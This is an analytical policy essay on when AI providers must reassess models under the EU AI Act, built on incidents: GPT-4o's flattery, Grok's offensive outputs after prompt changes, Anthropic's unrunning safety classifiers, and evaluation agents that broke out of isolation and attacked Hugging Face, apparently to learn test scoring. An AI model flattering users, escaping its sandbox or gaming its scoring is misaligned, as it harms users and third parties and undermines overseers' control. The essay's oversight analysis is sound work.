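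Small changes also add up. A company might correctly judge each of ten edits to a system prompt too minor for a new assessment, even if the tenth version behaves very differently from the one it last assessed. The company should compare each new version with the last assessed version as well as the previous one.

### GPT-4o's flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to the company's account of 2 May, the update had done well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy.

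The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Other changes in the same update may have contributed, although each had looked beneficial on its own. The new version flattered people, and OpenAI said it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

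Through users' feedback and its own monitoring, OpenAI recognised the problem within about two days. Staff changed the system prompt late on 27 April as a quick remedy. The next day they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had reassessed the model after changing it, but it wrongly assumed that its tests covered every behaviour that mattered. It had no test for sycophancy, and the user trial could not make up for this because people who enjoy flattery tend to approve of it. The new reward had the same weakness. OpenAI also said it had not fully realised how many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which made flattery more harmful than it would be in a coding tool. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measured results are good.

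### Grok's system prompt

xAI's Grok chatbot failed publicly at least three times in 2025 because of changes to its instructions. In February, its system prompt told it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee who had acted without approval. In May, after another unauthorised change, Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI then published its system prompts and promised to review changes to them and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

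The most serious failure followed on 7 July. At about 11 pm Pacific time, an update gave Grok instructions that included not being afraid to offend politically correct people and matching the tone of the post it was answering. Grok repeated extremist views from users' posts and praised Hitler. xAI switched off Grok's replies on X about 16 hours later, then removed the instructions. It said the underlying language model was not the cause.

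xAI had published little about how it tested the version of Grok that replies to posts on X, so outsiders can't tell what it had assessed. Any test with the earlier instructions would have lost much of its value once the instructions changed, even though the weights had not. The new review process did not prevent the July failure. xAI traced that failure to code that ran before the model received a post, and a review limited to the main system prompt could miss instructions added there.

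xAI could have tested such a change before release with little effort by running a few hundred stored posts through the old and new versions and comparing the replies. The set would have needed to include hateful posts, because the instruction to match a post's tone would do little harm when the post was polite.

### Anthropic's missing classifiers

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its models posed a very low risk of helping people make known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It later found that the classifiers meant to block such help had never run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The Next Web reports that the gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

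Outside vendors had vetted these people, and the screening for many of them was too weak to stop even the less capable kind of attacker Anthropic considers. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* gives the same figures and reports that Anthropic changed its rating from very low to "low but not negligible". Anthropic separately raised its misalignment rating, which Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes to recent cybersecurity incidents.

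To find out whether anyone had misused the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which 757 came from Anthropic's teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the other 62 and a sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations with possible dual uses but no clearly concerning misuse.

The result is reassuring, but the red-teaming sample was small. According to The Next Web, Anthropic acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have got a red-teaming job at a vendor. Their requests could then have passed for legitimate tests. The 30 transcripts sampled showed no misuse, but even if Anthropic chose them at random, about 30 of the 378 could still be harmful.

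The February assessment was already wrong when Anthropic published it, because the classifiers did not cover every route to the models. The setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled their logs, so there were no records of harmful requests to alert staff. But the lack of any flags could itself have been a warning. Anthropic's newest classifier design flagged about 0.05% of ordinary traffic in tests, and at that rate 133 million exchanges would have produced about 66,500 flags. Contractors' traffic differs from ordinary traffic, but even a tenth of that rate would have produced thousands.

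Clubic describes a second problem, which Anthropic learned of in April 2026. Contractors at a data-labelling company had obtained an access key that let them use the restricted Mythos Preview model outside their assigned work. They had access for several weeks, including two weeks of access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic closed the access within 90 minutes of hearing about it from outside the company. Anthropic now thinks it more likely that there are similar problems it does not know about.

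### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. To measure their full ability, it made them less likely to refuse requests, so the test's safety depended on isolating them. The isolation failed, and AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked.

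OpenAI was assessing the risk of a future release, but the assessment itself created a risk. A test to bring out a model's full ability runs the model at its most capable under its weakest controls, so the provider needs to assess the test before running it. The provider should consider what the model could reach if the isolation failed, who would notice, and how they would stop the model.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, OpenAI quarantined the research model at the centre of the incident and held back its largest planned training run. It later adopted the layers of protection described above.

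Anthropic's models had also breached outside organisations during evaluations, and the company took about three months to notice. The letter asks whether anyone at Anthropic or its testing partner Irregular saw unusual network traffic before 23 July, and whether anyone was responsible for reviewing the logs. The second question matters because collecting logs would not have helped if nobody was assigned to read them.

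Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices. The company also extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents, and began building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection.

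### When the AI Act requires a new assessment

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that a high-risk system meets the law's requirements, after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if it happens after release, the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment, and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

Providers can therefore avoid some new assessments by planning changes in advance. The provider of a credit-scoring system could specify in its first assessment that it will retrain the system each month on new repayment data, and set limits on how much the results may change. Retraining within those limits would not require a new assessment. Selling the system to landlords for choosing tenants would require one if that use was outside the system's original purpose and the system remained high-risk.

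Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider, with all the provider's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a high-risk purpose. An employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants could meet the last condition.

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale by collecting and analysing data on their performance. Like the other high-risk rules, these duties do not apply yet. The duties cover the whole system, so a new system prompt could count as a substantial modification even though the model's weights stay the same.

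### When the Code requires an update

For general-purpose models with systemic risk, Samwald and colleagues give five examples of grounds for updating the Model Report.

| Ground for an update | A case that resembles it |
|---|---|
| A condition that the provider listed in advance has occurred | Anthropic's gap, if the provider had listed "the classifiers do not cover all traffic" |
| The model's capabilities or tendencies have changed, for example through further training, new tools or more computing at inference | GPT-4o's flattery |
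| The model's use, or its integration into systems, has changed | Grok's new instructions |
| A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one | The Hugging Face attack |
| New developments suggest that the assessment was inaccurate | The discovery that GPT-4o's tests had omitted sycophancy |

The rules on general-purpose models did not yet apply when the GPT-4o and Grok cases occurred. Even now, flattery or offensive posts would require an update only if they affected a systemic risk, such as large-scale manipulation. A provider could reasonably conclude that a brief episode did not affect such a risk.

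The fourth ground covers incidents at other companies. After one developer's agents escape during a cyber evaluation, a competitor running similar tests has reason to check how well its own test environment is isolated. When a provider learns that its own model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, it normally has to send the AI Office an initial report within five days, or within two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure.

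Providers must also monitor their models after release. They can collect users' feedback, pay outsiders to report weaknesses, and search public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. They must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed. The provider normally can't block the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. This monitoring would find some problems sooner, but outsiders testing the public version of Claude would not have found a gap on the contractors' platforms.

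Some reviews are due even if nobody has noticed a problem. Providers must update the report on their most capable released models at least every six months unless, for example, the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. They must also review their framework at least every 12 months, including any cases where they failed to follow it. Between full assessments, they run lighter, often automated tests at points they choose in advance, such as after a given amount of further training or before giving more people access.

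### When a fine-tuner becomes the model's provider

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally counts as a provider only if the modification uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original model has systemic risk, the company must then also assess and mitigate the systemic risks of the modified version.

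Few fine-tuning runs come close to this limit. The longest fine-tuning attack in O'Brien and colleagues' filtering experiments used about 0.055% as many tokens as the original training. If each token took the same computing power in both, the attack used about one six-hundredth of the computing power that would make the attacker a provider. Removing a model's refusals can take much less computing power than this attack.

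The limit spares thousands of small businesses from duties designed for the largest developers, but it measures how much work a modification took rather than how much risk it added. A company could remove an open-weight model's safeguards with a short training run without taking on any duties under the rules for model providers, although other laws might still apply.

### Whether training-compute thresholds miss the risk

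The AI Act also uses the amount of computation used in training to identify models with systemic risk, and presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Running 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion useful operations a second would reach that number in about 29 days.

Ansari argues that such thresholds are no longer enough because capability increasingly comes from what happens after training. A model can make repeated attempts or reason for longer. Developers can connect it to tools and memory, or compress its abilities into a smaller model that runs on ordinary hardware. Ansari also cites four ways to build a highly capable model below the threshold:

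- fine-tuning a smaller existing model;
- reusing parts of other models;
- expanding an existing model;
- using far more computing at inference than would normally be efficient.

In Ansari's hypothetical example, a capability that would otherwise need 10²⁶ training operations might need only 10²⁴ if the model makes up the difference with more computation at inference. The second model would be well below the EU threshold. The developer pays for training once, while someone pays for the extra inference with every request. That could make widespread misuse expensive, but it would be much less of an obstacle to an attacker who needs only one success.

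The four cases support the argument that training compute is a poor guide to changes in risk. Grok's weights did not change when it received new instructions, and Anthropic's models had the same weights with and without the classifiers. The GPT-4o update probably used very little compute compared with the original training. A regulator would not have learned about the problem from the amount of training compute in any of these cases.

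However, Ansari's point that the AI Act does not address inference applies more to the threshold than to the duties that follow from it. Under the Code, using more compute at inference can be a reason to run new tests or update the Model Report. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, based on its capabilities or number of users. The gap is mainly a problem for models below the threshold that the Commission has not yet noticed.

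The threshold is still useful as a first screen. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, when there is no finished model to test, and a regulator can compare the estimate with the developer's chips and cloud bills. The threshold also spares most small developers a long assessment. Ansari accepts this use, and reports that other researchers who defend thresholds also want capability tests and monitoring after release. Falling below the threshold does not show that a model is safe, and a model above it needs more than one check.

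### Scheduled and triggered reassessment

A provider can reassess a model on fixed dates, after particular changes, or both. The four cases suggest that neither method is enough alone.

| Case | How long the problem lasted | A review every six months | A review triggered by change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About four days | Probably too late | OpenAI carried one out, but it lacked a test for sycophancy |
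| Grok in July | About 16 hours | Almost certainly too late | Would probably have caught it, if the test included hateful posts |
| Anthropic's classifiers | 11 months | Would have fallen within the gap, but could miss it by checking only documents | Would have caught it only by testing every route when the classifiers launched |
| Hugging Face | A few days | Probably too late | Could have caught weak isolation before the test with reduced refusals began |

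A review held every six months has about a 0.4% chance of falling within a 16-hour fault that occurs at a random time. An 11-month gap must overlap at least one such review. Anthropic's February report fell within the gap and still missed it, so regular reviews don't help unless the reviewers check that the controls are running.

Access to internal records can help reviewers check whether an assessment is still valid. Before publishing its August report, Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 review the section on misalignment, with access to much of the company's internal Slack, confidential documents and source code. According to Clubic, the review took 24 minutes and found the section broadly accurate. It also criticised one passage as more reassuring than the facts supported, because a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had repeatedly failed to exclude a collection of alignment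 research.

Scheduled reviews are better for catching gradual changes that no single event reveals, such as people turning to a chatbot for personal advice or attackers improving their methods. Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months and, with each model release, a system card describing the new model's abilities and risks. The two kinds of report can catch different problems if the periodic one includes new checks rather than just repeating the system cards.

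Reviews triggered by change are faster, but someone has to recognise that a change matters. A company that edits its system prompt every week also can't spend 20 working days on a full assessment of each edit. It could run a fixed set of automated tests after every edit, and carry out a full assessment if the results move beyond a set limit or the model gets a new tool.

For controls such as classifiers, a provider can also send a harmless test request through every route each day. The request should trigger the control, and software checks that the control blocked and recorded it. If Anthropic had done this on the contractors' platforms, it could have found the gap within a day.

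A provider also has to decide what to do while it investigates a failed check. The safest default is usually to return to the last version that passed, so the provider needs to keep that version ready to run, along with its system prompt and filter settings. OpenAI quickly reduced GPT-4o's flattery with a new system prompt but needed another day to restore the old model. If a fault could cause serious harm within hours, the provider may have to switch the feature off first, as xAI did with Grok's replies.
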